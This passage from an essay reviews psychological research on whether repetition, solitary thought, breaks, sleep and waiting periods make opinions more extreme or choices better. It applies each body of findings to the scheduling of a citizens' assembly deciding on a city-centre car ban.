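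In an earlier experiment with 150 students, repetition made opinions more extreme when the students had to choose between two words, such as "good" and "bad", but not when they marked a nine-point scale each time. Downing and colleagues think students remembered roughly where they had put their mark and stuck to it. The direct comparison between the two formats was inconclusive, but it gives organisers some reason to prefer a graded scale to a show of hands.

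Downing and colleagues found something similar for colours. Students repeatedly named the colour of Chinese characters printed in shades between red and blue. The more often they had seen a character, the closer to pure red or pure blue they later placed it. This would mean that the effect has little to do with values or with defending a position. But better memory might produce the same pattern, because people who have forgotten a colour probably guess near the middle. Norris (2011), in a dissertation on the effect, explored the possibility that people misread the rating scale and report how sure they are instead of how strongly they feel, which would change their ratings without changing their opinions.

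Repetition is hard to avoid in a group. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, separated the effect of talking from the effect of listening. They formed 35 groups of four students who broadly agreed on five issues. The members met in pairs for one minute at a time, each speaking for thirty seconds. A fixed schedule determined who talked about what, so some students spoke often about an issue and heard little about it, while others did the opposite.

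Each additional time a student stated a view, it ended up about 0.09 points further from neutral, again on a scale with 14 points on each side. Each additional person they heard from added about 0.21 points, a borderline statistically significant result. Hearing about the issue more often had no reliable effect by itself.

These numbers are small, but so was the total shift. Opinions on issues that the groups discussed ended up about one point more extreme than opinions on issues they didn't. The average student spoke 2.6 times about each of the five issues, so repetition would account for roughly a quarter of that point. Speaking had a larger effect in groups whose members picked up one another's arguments. A second experiment confirmed this by telling some groups to reuse arguments and others to avoid it.

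Downing and colleagues suspected that the effect of repetition would wear off. If so, a vote taken right after a long round of speeches would record opinions at their most extreme.

### When thinking makes people more moderate

Some people become more moderate when they think alone. Clarkson, Valente and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Reflection on Attitude-Inconsistent Information*, found that people who fear being wrong spend more of their time on thoughts that go against their own opinion. Depending on how confident they are in their thoughts, they either accept the opposing thoughts and become more moderate, or refute them and become more extreme. A juror who worries about convicting an innocent person probably fears being wrong more than a student rating a painting does.

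The kind of thinking may also matter. In one of Tesser's studies, people afraid of public speaking had to explain where their fear came from. They were less afraid during a short speech than people who had only thought about public speaking. Asking where a belief came from can reveal that it has a weak basis, such as a single embarrassing afternoon at school.

*Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013) reported that people became more moderate after they tried to explain in detail how a policy would work, but not after they listed their reasons for supporting it. Two later teams failed to replicate the finding, according to FORRT's entry of the same name in an online atlas of replications.

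Min (2005), in *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification*, compared mere thought with analysing reasons in 204 participants, who considered either alcohol or non-organic food. When Min measured their attitudes with several questions, mere thought made them slightly more extreme and analysing reasons made them slightly more moderate. When Min used a single question, this contrast disappeared. Both kinds of thinking then made some women's attitudes more extreme and others' more moderate, and had little effect on men's. The effect depends too much on the questionnaire to guide decisions about how long deliberation should last.

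### How well the effect holds up

The mere thought effect has a long record of positive results, many from Tesser, his collaborator Christopher Leone and their colleagues. But two undergraduates whom Leone supervised failed to find it. Fowler gave 162 students either 45 or 90 seconds to think about each of four issues on which they held moderate opinions, and the extra time made no difference. Gladding gave 159 students either 30 or 90 seconds and scored each student from −4 (all four opinions became milder) to +4 (all four became more extreme). The two groups averaged −0.12 and 0.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

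Gladding also asked the students to list their thoughts. About 69 per cent of the thoughts fitted the student's original opinion, whether the students had thought for 30 seconds or 90. Students whose thoughts were more one-sided tended to become more extreme, as Tesser's account predicts, but the extra minute didn't make their thoughts any more one-sided. Gladding suggests that they knew too little about the international issues to think of much. That explanation works less well for Fowler's students, who considered some familiar issues, such as free parking for professors.

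Neither study kept any group from thinking, so they are evidence against an effect of extra seconds, but not against an effect of thinking itself. A much larger experiment in Blumenau (2025), *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, comes closer to testing that. Blumenau asked more than 4,000 people in Britain for their positions on issues such as the minimum wage and the top rate of tax. Half first had to think carefully and write down as many reasons for their view as they could.

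On average, opinions were no further apart among people who wrote reasons than among those who answered straight away, even though the instructions asked only for reasons on the person's own side, which should have made opinions more extreme. A second sample gave the same result. Writing reasons didn't bring people closer together either. Blumenau included people who already held the most extreme position available and so couldn't move further, whereas Fowler and Gladding selected moderate opinions. That difference might hide a small effect but is unlikely to hide a large one.

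On this evidence, a minute or two of solitary thought can make some opinions more extreme, but often it doesn't, and it is unlikely to split an assembly into hostile camps. Opinions seem most likely to become more extreme when people already know enough to supply their own arguments, have nothing in front of them to check those arguments against, and don't much mind being wrong.

Cutting solitary thought can therefore prevent some hardening of opinion as well as some insight, and the balance depends on what people have to think about. If the organisers of the car-ban assembly dropped half an hour of silent reflection before the first speaker, members would lose little and would have less chance to talk themselves further into their first opinion. If the organisers dropped the same half-hour after a doctor had presented unexpected figures on asthma, members would lose time to consider evidence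 that could change their minds. When a shorter process leaves people with milder opinions, they may have understood less, or they may only have had less time to reinforce what they already thought.

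## What breaks and sleep add to a decision

Compressing a deliberation removes breaks and nights, when people mostly aren't thinking about the question. Many people believe that a hard problem gets easier when they leave it alone for a while, and that a big decision should wait until morning. If nothing useful happens during breaks and nights, though, an assembly can do without them.

Psychologists call setting a problem aside and returning to it later *incubation*. Graham Wallas introduced the term about a century ago, drawing on the mathematician Henri Poincaré's memories of solutions that came to him suddenly. Such memories are weak evidence. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, points out that Poincaré was recalling events from nearly thirty years earlier, and that the famous story of Coleridge composing *Kubla Khan* in a dream is false.

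### The same work with a gap in the middle

In the standard incubation experiment, one group works on a problem for a fixed time, does something unrelated, then goes back to the problem. A comparison group works for the same total working time without a break. For example, one group might work for ten minutes, do a crossword for fifteen and work for another ten, while the other works for twenty minutes straight. Both groups spend 20 minutes on the problem, but the first group's work is spread over 35 minutes, so the experiment is a small-scale test of packing.

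Some of these experiments use insight problems, which have one solution that people tend to miss until they see the problem differently. Others use divergent tasks, in which people try to think of many new ideas, such as unusual uses for a brick.

In *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, Sio and Ormerod (2009) combined 117 studies and found that breaks improved performance by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who took a break did better than about 61 per cent of the people who worked straight through. Breaks helped more with divergent tasks than with word or visual puzzles.

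The benefit of a break was larger when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and smaller when they spent the break on something demanding. With word puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than resting. Sio and Ormerod also examined the length of the break, but they don't mention an advantage for longer breaks in their abstract.

*Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a newer analysis of 195 results from 52 studies, found a somewhat larger average effect of 0.393 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.253 to 0.533. This means the typical person who took a break did better than about 65 per cent of those who didn't. Unlike Sio and Ormerod, Liu and colleagues found that the effect was about the same whether the task during the break was easy or demanding. The effect was different with misleading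 hints than with helpful or irrelevant ones, but the abstract is unclear about whether it was larger or smaller.

This gives the car-ban assembly some reason to keep breaks in its timetable and to put them after members have struggled with a problem rather than before. It is a much weaker reason for gaps of three or four weeks.

### What happens during a break

How long a break has to be depends on why it helps. One explanation is that people get stuck on a wrong approach and a break lets them forget it. In one experiment that Gilhooly describes, people tried to solve word problems that came with misleading hints. After a break, those who had forgotten the hints were more likely to find the answer, and longer breaks led to more forgetting.

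But a break may help people start afresh just by turning their attention elsewhere, even if they forget nothing. The psychologist Segal gave people a geometry puzzle and let them work until they felt stuck. They then spent either four or twelve minutes on a crossword or a newspaper. Both breaks helped, and the longer one helped no more than the shorter.

Deliberate forgetting might replace the break. Gauselmann and Tempel (2024), in *Preventing fixation*, report evidence that people are less likely to get stuck on misleading items that an experimenter has told them to forget. Another way to escape a wrong approach is to give the problem to someone who has never tried it. An assembly could do that by swapping members between tables, without adding an hour to the timetable.

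A different explanation is *spreading activation*. Thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall, and this may continue for a while after attention has moved on. Someone who gives up looking for a word that goes with "cottage", "blue" and "mouse" might then think of "cheese" over lunch.

To test whether breaks help only because people forget wrong approaches, researchers have interrupted people straight after giving them the instructions, before they could get stuck. In an experiment by Gilhooly and colleagues, people who had this immediate break produced more and newer uses for everyday objects than people who had a break halfway through, and both groups did better than people who had no break. Forgetting a wrong approach can't explain the benefit of the immediate break.

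People might also secretly think about the problem during the break. If so, they should do worse at the task they are given to fill it. Gilhooly's participants solved anagrams or rotated shapes in their heads, and did at least as well as people who had no other problem waiting. That makes secret thinking an unlikely explanation in the laboratory. Assembly members are free to think about the car ban between weekends, and many presumably do, so some of what looks like incubation there would be ordinary thinking time.

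Breaks also expose people to the outside world. *Creativity*, a review of the causes of incubation, lists rest and helpful cues from the environment among the older explanations. A member who can't see how shops would get their deliveries under a car ban might see a cargo bike on the way home. A longer break gives more chances for this, but an organiser who showed members how ten other cities handle deliveries would probably give them more useful cues in an hour than they would get from a month of walking about.

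### The claim that distraction improves choices

In 2004 and 2006 the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues argued that people choose better between complicated options, such as cars or flats, if they stop thinking about them for a few minutes. According to their theory, unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought and continues while a person does a puzzle. The BBC reported the idea under the headline "Sleep on it, decision-makers told", although the participants had only spent a few minutes on an unrelated task.

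In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) combined the results of six early experiments by supporters of the theory. Of the distracted participants, 62 per cent chose the best option, compared with 31 per cent of those who had deliberated. But about half of the other researchers who tried to repeat the finding failed.

Supporters thought the effect was real but appeared only under certain conditions. In 2011, Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues combined published and unpublished results and found an average advantage for distraction of about 0.22 standard deviations. The advantage varied with how complicated the choice was, how long the distraction lasted, and whether the distracting task was a word search or anagrams.

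Critics suspected that the advantage for distraction was due to chance. In most of these experiments each person makes a single choice, which depends on their memory, motivation and knowledge of cars, among other things. When the groups are small, one can easily end up with more attentive people than the other. An early review by Acker found a statistically significant advantage in only five of 17 experiments. Those five had the largest effects and the smallest samples.

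Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested the two explanations with 399 students in Amsterdam, using the conditions Strick's team had found most favourable. The students saw 48 facts about four cars or four flats, one every two and a half seconds. The best option had nine good features out of twelve, the worst had three and the other two had six each. Every student made one choice after three minutes of word searches and another after deliberating, either for three minutes or for as long as they liked.

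Participants chose the best option 61.9 per cent of the time after the word search and 58.2 per cent of the time after deliberating, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figure for distraction is almost identical to the one in the early experiments, but people who deliberated did much better than their earlier counterparts, who had done little better than guessing. Because the procedures differed, this comparison only suggests that the original effect came from unusually poor results after deliberation.

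The results were about eight times more likely if distraction has no effect than if it has the large effect seen in the supporters' experiments. They are weaker evidence against a smaller effect.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues then combined 61 experiments, including their own. Forty-five showed no significant difference, four favoured deliberation, and twelve, which were among the less precise, favoured distraction. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but correcting for small studies that had probably gone unpublished reduced it to 0.018. The corrected estimate has a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14, so a slight advantage for either remains possible, but there is no good evidence that people should distract themselves instead of deliberating.

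More surprisingly, deliberating didn't help either. Students who could take as long as they liked spent only 23 seconds on average, and those who took longer were no more accurate. Nieuwenstein and colleagues think that most had made up their minds while the facts were still appearing, much as Klein and O'Brien's participants did with the paintings. If so, the experiment compares two ways of spending time after a decision and doesn't fairly test deliberation on a question that people can't settle at first sight.

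Their analysis covered choices between options with many features and left out studies of creativity, so it doesn't undermine Gilhooly's evidence that interruptions help people think of new uses for a brick. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* still defends the idea of unconscious analytical thinking during breaks, but as an explanation of how people solve insight problems.

### Separating sleep from delay

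A night's sleep differs from a break spent on a crossword because it changes memory. New memories become more stable over time, a process called *consolidation*, and many experiments have found that sleep helps. *Effects of wakeful rest on memory consolidation* (2025) reports that quiet rest helps too. So if people judge better the next morning, the reason could be sleep, rest or the passage of time.

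Researchers use a twelve-hour design to separate the effects of a break from those of sleep. All participants wait the same time between seeing the options and choosing, but only half sleep during the wait. The times below are examples.

| Group | Sees the options | Chooses | Sleeps in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 9 am | 9 pm | No |
| Sleep | 9 pm | 9 am | Yes |
| Morning control | 9 am | Soon after | No |
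| Evening control | 9 pm | Soon after | No |

The first two groups also learn and choose at different times of day, so the control groups test whether people remember or choose differently in the evening. These controls don't rule out interference with memory from the conversations and advertisements that fill a day awake but not a night. The design can therefore show that a night has an effect that a day doesn't, but not whether sleep actively produces that effect or just keeps distractions away.

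Karmarkar, Shiv and Spencer (2017) used this design to study shopping. Sleep Review's *Sleep may counter impulse buys* describes the first of their two experiments. In it, 62 people learned about four laptop bags, knowing that some participants would win the bag they chose. Those who slept remembered more of the bags' good points than those who spent the twelve hours awake.

Remembering the bags better didn't make people keener on them. In the second experiment, people's desire to buy their favourite bag rose less over the twelve hours if they had slept. Spencer said in an interview quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Sleep on it* (2016) that people who chose on the same day felt better about their choice. According to the published summary, sleep only failed to bring an overall gain in satisfaction, which is a weaker claim. Spencer suggested that choosing may be harder when several options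 have good points.

Sleep Review also quotes Spencer's view that "Sleep makes us more rational about the decision". The experiments show that people wanted a bag less, but they don't establish that this was more rational, because they don't show that the bag was a bad buy.

### First impressions the next day

Better evidence for waiting overnight comes from experiments in which the researchers knew how much each option was worth. *First impressions or good endings* (Sinclair, Wang and Adcock, 2024) reports nine studies, with 569 participants in total, that used an imaginary garage sale. Participants opened boxes of objects one item at a time and saw what each item was worth, such as an old alarm clock worth little or a nice lamp worth more (Duke Today, *Yet Another Reason Why You Should Sleep on it*, 2024). They earned real money according to the boxes they chose.

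All the boxes had the same total value, but the valuable items came first in some and in the middle, at the end or evenly mixed with the junk in others. People who judged the boxes soon afterwards strongly preferred those that started with valuable items, and overestimated their value by about 10 per cent. Yet they were worse at remembering which items in those boxes had been valuable. Sinclair and colleagues think that finding valuable items early gave people a better impression of the whole box, even as they forgot the details.

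After a night's delay, a strong start no longer gave a box an advantage. People liked a box with a cluster of valuable items equally well whether the cluster came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Duke Today quotes Sinclair describing these choices as more rational. They do seem fairer to the later items, but people apparently still had another bias, preferring a box with a cluster to an evenly mixed one of the same value.

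In the last study, participants evaluated the boxes shortly after opening them, and their preference for a strong start lasted. An early judgment seems to fix the first impression before a night's sleep can weaken it. Something similar may have happened to Bago and colleagues' participants, whose rushed first answers made them less accurate about some headlines.

These results challenge the accumulation model's assumption that a lean doesn't fade by itself. If a night removed the lean in the earlier example and left the evidence intact, the chance of choosing the option the evidence favours at T = 1 would rise from 21 to 58 per cent without any further thought. Reaching 58 per cent by thinking alone would take almost eight times as much thinking time.

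The garage sale experiments can't show that sleep was responsible, because nobody waited equally long while awake. The supplement by Sinclair and colleagues shows that the same-day and next-day results come from separate studies, so differences between the groups of participants could also have contributed. The objects also had prices that people could add up, and nobody knows whether a first speech about children's asthma would lose its advantage over a later speech about small shops in the same way.

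If it does, the car-ban assembly could fix this by hearing its last speaker on Saturday afternoon and voting on Sunday morning, which takes one night instead of four weeks. It should avoid a show of hands on Saturday evening. The organisers could also have different tables hear the speakers in different orders. That would balance the influence of the first speech across the room, but each member would still be swayed by the one they heard first.

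### Sleep and hidden rules

The most famous evidence for sleeping on a problem is Wagner, Gais and colleagues' (2004) *Sleep inspires insight*. People worked through sequences of numbers step by step and gradually got faster, but they could skip most of the work if they discovered a hidden rule. More than twice as many people discovered it after a night's sleep as after an equal time awake.

Later studies have had mixed results. *Sleep does not promote solving classical insight problems and magic tricks* (Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues, 2018) found no benefit from sleep on either kind of problem. Those tasks differ from the numbers task, in which people keep meeting examples of the rule without looking for it. Sleep might help people notice a pattern in their experience but do little to help them figure out how a magic trick is done.

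Even experiments on hidden rules have produced conflicting results. Lacaux and colleagues (2021) gave people a short nap between two sessions of the numbers task and reported a large benefit from N1, the lightest stage of sleep, but the benefit disappeared if people went on to the deeper stage, N2. In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments in a perceptual insight task*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) tried to replicate this with a different task. Participants watched clouds of moving dots and learned which of two buttons to press. At first, only the direction of movement indicated the correct button. Later, the colour of the dots did too, and people who noticed suddenly became much more accurate.

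The table shows the percentage of people in each experiment who found the hidden rule after the break.

| Experiment | Stayed awake | N1 sleep only | Reached N2 sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacaux and colleagues | 30 | 83 | 14 |
| Löwe and colleagues | 55.5 | 63.6 | 85.7 |

N2 sleep seemed to prevent insight in the first experiment but promote it in the second. The second result contradicted the predictions that Löwe and colleagues had registered in advance. Their final analysis included only 68 people, and the difference between N1 and N2 could be due to chance. The experimenters also couldn't control how deeply each person slept. People who fall asleep quickly in a laboratory may differ from those who don't, although a reaction test found no difference in alertness between the groups.

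Memory can change during sleep without producing a solution. In *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026) asked French participants how Zoe could throw a stone that lands in the sky. The answer is that she is playing hopscotch, because in France the last part of the chalk diagram is called the sky. Participants who hadn't solved the riddle then spent 90 minutes either doing a jigsaw or napping.

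Before and after the break, participants rated pairs of riddle-related words by how closely the two belonged together. People who reached REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, came to see distant ideas as more closely related than people who stayed awake did. They solved the riddle no more often, although such a change ought to help. Four of the 20 people who stayed awake found the answer, as did five of the 44 who had REM sleep and one of the 20 who slept without reaching it. With only ten solvers, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it provides no evidence for one.

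Losing sleep may harm creative thinking less than one would expect. Motomura, Iwayama and colleagues (2026), in *Partial sleep deprivation with a 2-h time-in-bed*, compared men who had spent only two hours in bed with men who had slept normally. They found no clear effect on a test of unusual word associations or on puzzles with geometric pieces. The study had only 27 participants, so it does not justify keeping an assembly up all night.

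If sleep does help, there may be ways to get the benefit sooner. *Memory reactivation generates new adaptive behaviours* describes a preregistered experiment in which prompting people's memories while they rested awake made them better at discovering connections they had not directly learned. PsyPost's *Scientists use dream engineering to boost creative problem solving during REM sleep* describes an attempt to direct people's dreams towards unsolved problems. Both approaches are based on the idea that the brain does a particular job during sleep or rest. If the benefit comes from that job rather than from the number of hours, researchers may eventually learn to speed it up.

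### Moral questions after a week

There is little research on whether sleep changes moral judgments, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five. These questions have no agreed answer, unlike riddles or choices between flats where the experimenter counts each flat's good features.

Cellini, Mercurio and Sarlo (*Sleeping over moral dilemmas modulates utilitarian decision-making*, 2021) expected a week of normal sleep to make moral dilemmas less upsetting. On Greene's theory, people who are less upset should be more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The researchers gave 35 students in Italy a set of dilemmas, had them wear a movement tracker at night, and gave them a second set a week later. Each set had twelve dilemmas like the footbridge, where the death is the means of saving the others, and twelve like the switch that diverts the trolley, where the death is a side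 effect.

The students became less willing to make the sacrifice. In dilemmas like the switch, they approved of it 69 per cent of the time in the first session and 60 per cent in the second. In dilemmas like the footbridge, approval barely changed, from 13 to 11 per cent. Their ratings of how upsetting the decisions felt didn't reliably change, so calmer emotions can't easily explain the result. They also answered faster the second time.

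Cellini and colleagues suggest that sleep may have strengthened the memory of moral rules such as the one against killing. In dilemmas like the footbridge, students who slept better did turn further against the sacrifice. But that finding was exploratory and didn't hold for dilemmas like the switch, where the overall change was larger.

A more basic weakness of the design is that every student had slept, waited a week, and answered thirty dilemmas by the second session, and any of these could have caused the change. In an earlier nap experiment by the same group, people judged the sacrifice less acceptable after two hours whether they had napped or stayed awake, which suggests sleep wasn't the cause. Two other teams kept people awake, one for a full night and the other for 53 hours, and neither found a change in moral judgment.

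The second set also contained different dilemmas, which the researchers had matched to the first set for the number of lives at stake and for emotional force, so the students weren't reconsidering a case they had slept on. An assembly member who goes home unsure about the car ban comes back to the same ban, with the same neighbours to think about, and the experiment doesn't show how a week affects that kind of doubt.

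Suter and Hertwig's students became more willing to sacrifice one person after three minutes, while Cellini's became less willing after a week. These results don't fit the view that more time steadily pushes people towards calculation. Neither result is strong, and even if both are right, they give no reason to prefer the later judgment to the earlier one. Someone who thinks such cases should be decided by how many people are saved, for example, will think the week made the judgments of Cellini's students worse.

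Deciding what to do about cars in a city centre involves both kinds of question. Members have to invent workable proposals, such as permits for disabled drivers or deliveries before 10 a.m., which resembles the divergent tasks where breaks help most. They also have to decide how much they value quieter streets compared with easy parking. Breaks may well lead to better proposals, but there is little evidence that breaks or sleep would improve how members weigh one value against another.

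## How waiting changes choices made in anger or impatience

An angry person may calm down during a wait without thinking about the question any further, and an impatient one may find it easier to hold out for something better. Lawmakers count on this when they impose *cooling-off periods*. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann (2026) lists laws that make people wait before buying a gun, having an abortion or getting divorced, and others that let consumers cancel a large purchase. When an assembly meets over several weekends, the time between them serves as a cooling-off period, and compressing the schedule removes it.

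### Ten minutes before answering

Researchers often study anger with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, such as €10, with a second player. If the second player accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept €1, but most people refuse offers that low.

Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that a wait of about ten minutes changes this. They had 168 students in Maastricht play the game once, half as proposers, and fill in a questionnaire. One group of responders answered the offer before filling in the questionnaire, while the other saw the offer first but answered after the questionnaire. Responders accepted fewer than 20 per cent of low offers when they answered at once, and 60 to 80 per cent when the questionnaire came first. In an earlier version of the paper, which gives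 figures for each offer, nobody accepted €1 straight away, but 66 per cent did after the wait. For €2, acceptance rose from 16 to 75 per cent.

Both groups filled in the questionnaire, so nobody could leave sooner by answering in a particular way. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because each group had only 42 responders and only some of them received a low offer.

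### A day to reconsider

In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) gave people much longer and found a much smaller change. Their internet experiment had 1,250 participants, mostly German students. Proposers could offer either an even split or two units out of ten. Responders gave an answer, then learned that they would get an email 24 hours later with a chance to change it. Some participants played for cash, at one euro per unit. Others played for lottery tickets, each with a one in 500 chance of winning €500. A ticket was also worth one euro on average, but the large prize made the stakes seem higher.

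Refusals of the unfair offer fell from 27.7 to 20.5 per cent with lottery tickets, but only from 42.6 to 39.4 per cent with cash. The table compares these results with those from Maastricht, showing acceptances instead of refusals.

| | Maastricht, cash | Internet, cash | Internet, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responders with a low offer | Some of 42 per group | 94 | 112 |
| Length of the wait | 10 minutes | 24 hours | 24 hours |
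| Answered before the wait | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accepted without waiting | Under 20% | 57% | 72% |
| Accepted after waiting | 60–80% | 61% | 79% |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes seem high, but their evidence is thin. In the lottery group, eleven people switched from refusing to accepting and three switched the other way. In the cash group, nine switched to accepting and six to refusing. So 35 per cent of those who first refused lottery tickets later accepted, compared with 23 per cent of those who first refused cash. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

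Stakes can't explain why the Maastricht students changed so much more either, since they were also deciding about one or two euros in cash. A more likely reason is that they hadn't yet answered. People who have said no may want to stay consistent, and Oechssler and colleagues accept that this could have hidden part of the effect of cooling off. People also kept their first answers in the headline and garage sale experiments. Another possible reason is that more than four in five Maastricht students refused a low offer at first, probably including many who were only mildly annoyed, while the smaller group who refused online may have been less willing to change their minds. An experiment could show how much the early answer matters by asking half the responders for one and then making everyone wait equally long.

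For the car-ban assembly, this suggests taking a break after a heated exchange and before anyone declares a position. Ten minutes at that point may help more than a day's pause after members have publicly taken sides.

### What people do while they wait

The evidence that fading anger explains the change is mixed. Neo, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games*, also found that people refused fewer offers after a delay. In a follow-up study, people reported more satisfaction and less disappointment after waiting. But those who felt more satisfied were more likely to refuse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if better moods led people to accept. Delay had no effect in an investment game, in which people decide how to repay someone who has trusted them with money. Waiting may therefore weaken the urge to punish but not the urge to return a favour.

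The effect of waiting also depends on what people think about while they wait. Wang, Sivanathan and colleagues (2011), in *Retribution and emotional regulation*, ran five experiments on people who could pay to punish someone for not cooperating. A delay reduced punishment by reducing negative emotions. But people punished less if they spent the delay on a distracting task, and more if they dwelt on their anger. The delay made no difference for people who tried to see the situation differently.

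Time alone therefore doesn't cool anger. The Maastricht questionnaires may have worked because they took the students' minds off the offer. One of the three versions asked about social justice, which might have kept the unfairness in mind. It made no detectable difference, but only about fourteen responders per version had to wait, so a difference could have been missed. An assembly member who spends the three weeks between assembly weekends arguing online with opponents of the car ban could well come back angrier.

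People may also change what they compare the offer with, judging €2 first against the €8 that the proposer keeps and later against getting nothing. Of the eleven people in the lottery group who relented, nine gave a reason along the lines of "two lottery tickets are better than none". One said that this reason had outweighed a wish to retaliate against the proposer, and another reported thinking less about the proposer the second time. These remarks are consistent with a change in comparison, but also with fading anger, which would make the proposer's share easier to ignore. Oechssler and colleagues asked about emotions only at the final decision, so they couldn't measure whether anger had faded. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by measuring anger before and after the wait, and reminding only half the responders of the proposer's share when they decide.

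### Choosing when to do the work

Impatience is easier to study than anger, because an experimenter can delay a choice without first provoking anyone. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022) asked 122 online workers to divide a dull job, counting zeros in tables, between two one-hour work periods. Postponing work usually meant doing more of it. For example, a worker could count 40 tables in the first hour, 60 in the second, or a mixture. Finishing early didn't end the session sooner, so the only advantage of postponing work was having free time first.

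One group chose immediately before the first work period. A second group also chose then, but had seen the options and waited an hour first. The second group put about five more tables into the first hour, and put all the work there in 73 per cent of their choices, compared with 46 per cent in the first group.

Standard theories of impatience can't explain this difference. In the simplest, *exponential discounting*, each hour of delay multiplies the weight of a cost by the same factor, δ. A popular alternative, *present bias*, also multiplies the weight of any cost that isn't immediate by a second factor, β, which is less than one. When a person chooses just before the first work period, that period has a weight of 1 and the next has a weight of δ or βδ, depending on the theory. These weights are the same whether or not the person has known about the choice for an hour, so both theories predict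 that the wait will make no difference.

Present bias does predict that planning ahead will help. To test this, Imas and colleagues had a third group make a binding choice an hour before the first work period. A fourth group also waited an hour, but saw the options only once the hour was up. The table shows what present bias predicts for a worker with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 who must do either 40 tables first or 60 later. The last column gives the actual average number of tables in the first hour, out of a possible 40, across four sets of options.

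| Group | 40 tables first feel like | 60 tables later feel like | Prediction | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose at once | 40 | 36 | Postpone | 30.4 |
| Saw options, waited, chose | 40 | 36 | Postpone | 35.4 |
| Chose an hour ahead | 24 | 36 | Work first | 31.6 |
| Waited, saw options, chose | 40 | 36 | Postpone | 29.1 |

The second group did better than the people who made a binding choice an hour ahead, so its result probably can't be explained by people privately making a plan at the start and keeping to it. The fourth group's results show that an hour's wait wasn't enough and that people also needed to know what they would be choosing between.

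Imas and colleagues think that people used the hour to imagine the work, and that what seemed to be impatience was partly a failure to picture the later work. In a model they adapt, future effort gets a weight of 1/(1 + n), where n measures how hazily a person pictures it. If n is 2/3, the weight is 0.6, so 60 later tables feel like 36 and the person postpones rather than doing 40 first. If an hour's thought halves n, the weight rises to 0.75, the 60 tables feel like 45, and doing 40 first looks better.

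On this account, as in the accumulation model, waiting helps because people think during the wait, so someone who could imagine the work faster would need less time. The experiment doesn't prove this, because nobody recorded the workers' thoughts or tried replacing the hour with five minutes of concentrated thinking. Imas and colleagues leave open how long a wait must last and whether telling people to think would help.

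A laboratory experiment repeated the comparison between choosing at once and waiting with 72 people, who couldn't consult anyone. The waiting group again put more work into the first hour, by about four tables. They scored no better than the other group on a short test of reflective thinking, which they hadn't seen before the wait. The wait had improved one choice without making people more thoughtful in general. The laboratory experiment had no group that chose an hour ahead, so the finding that waiting beats planning comes only from the online experiment, which had about thirty people per group.

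### Flour today or more flour later

Imas and colleagues also tested a waiting period at a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon for cassava flour, a staple food there. Some could exchange it the same day for one bag or come back later and get one extra bag for each day they delayed, up to five. The others had to wait until the next day before they had the same choice.

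Of the customers who could use the coupon at once, 25 per cent took a single bag at the first opportunity, compared with 9 per cent of those who had to wait a day. Some of this gap may not be due to reflection. On the first day customers were already in the shop, while after the wait everyone had to make another trip. Those offered flour immediately may also have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later. Imas and colleagues found that differences in trust, distance and access to food didn't account for the result, but they regard the field study as weaker evidence than the other two.

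The waiting period also helped customers less than the headline figures suggest. Among customers who didn't take the first bag, those who had waited cashed in 0.73 days sooner than the others. These figures imply that the waiting group received no more flour on average. The wait stopped some people from taking the smallest amount, but fewer people in the waiting group held out for the largest. Customers who passed up flour on the first day also had a night to think, which may be why they caught up.

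### Waiting can make a reward seem more valuable

Waiting can also increase patience for reasons that have little to do with further thought. In *When waiting to choose increases patience*, Dai and Fishbach (2013) offered 84 American students a chance to win either $50 or, 20 days later, $55. In one group, the $50 was three days away, and 31 per cent chose the $55. In a second group, the $50 was 30 days away, and 56 per cent chose the $55. A third group heard about the 30-day offer but had to wait 27 days before choosing. By then the $50 was three days away for them too, but 86 per cent chose the $55.

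Dai and Fishbach argue that people who have waited for something infer that it must be worth having, which makes the difference between a good version and a better one seem more important. In a second experiment, with music players, people rated the choice as more important if they had waited. In a third, with chocolates, waiting didn't reliably make a further delay seem shorter or less unpleasant.

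Another experiment separated the feeling of having waited from time to think. Dai and Fishbach led some of 239 students to think of their wait for a brand of chocolates as dating from when they last ate some, and others to think of it as just beginning. Nobody got extra time to consider the options. Students who thought of the wait as longer were more willing to wait for a bigger box. But when the choice was whether to pay for faster delivery of a single box, they were *less* patient. If waiting simply made people more reflective, or taught them that delays are bearable, they should have become more patient in both cases.

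This explanation fits counting zeros less well, because nobody was looking forward to that chore. Different kinds of waiting probably affect choices in different ways. An AI that reasoned through 27 days' worth of arguments in a minute might not reproduce a preference that came from having waited.

### Whether the later choice is better

Some delayed choices are better by a standard that doesn't depend on the delay. For example, counting 40 tables is better than counting 60 for the same pay, at least for someone who doesn't much mind when their free time comes. The standard is even clearer for gun laws. Imas and colleagues cite research that found waiting periods reduced gun homicides by as much as 17 per cent, and other work linking them to fewer firearm suicides.

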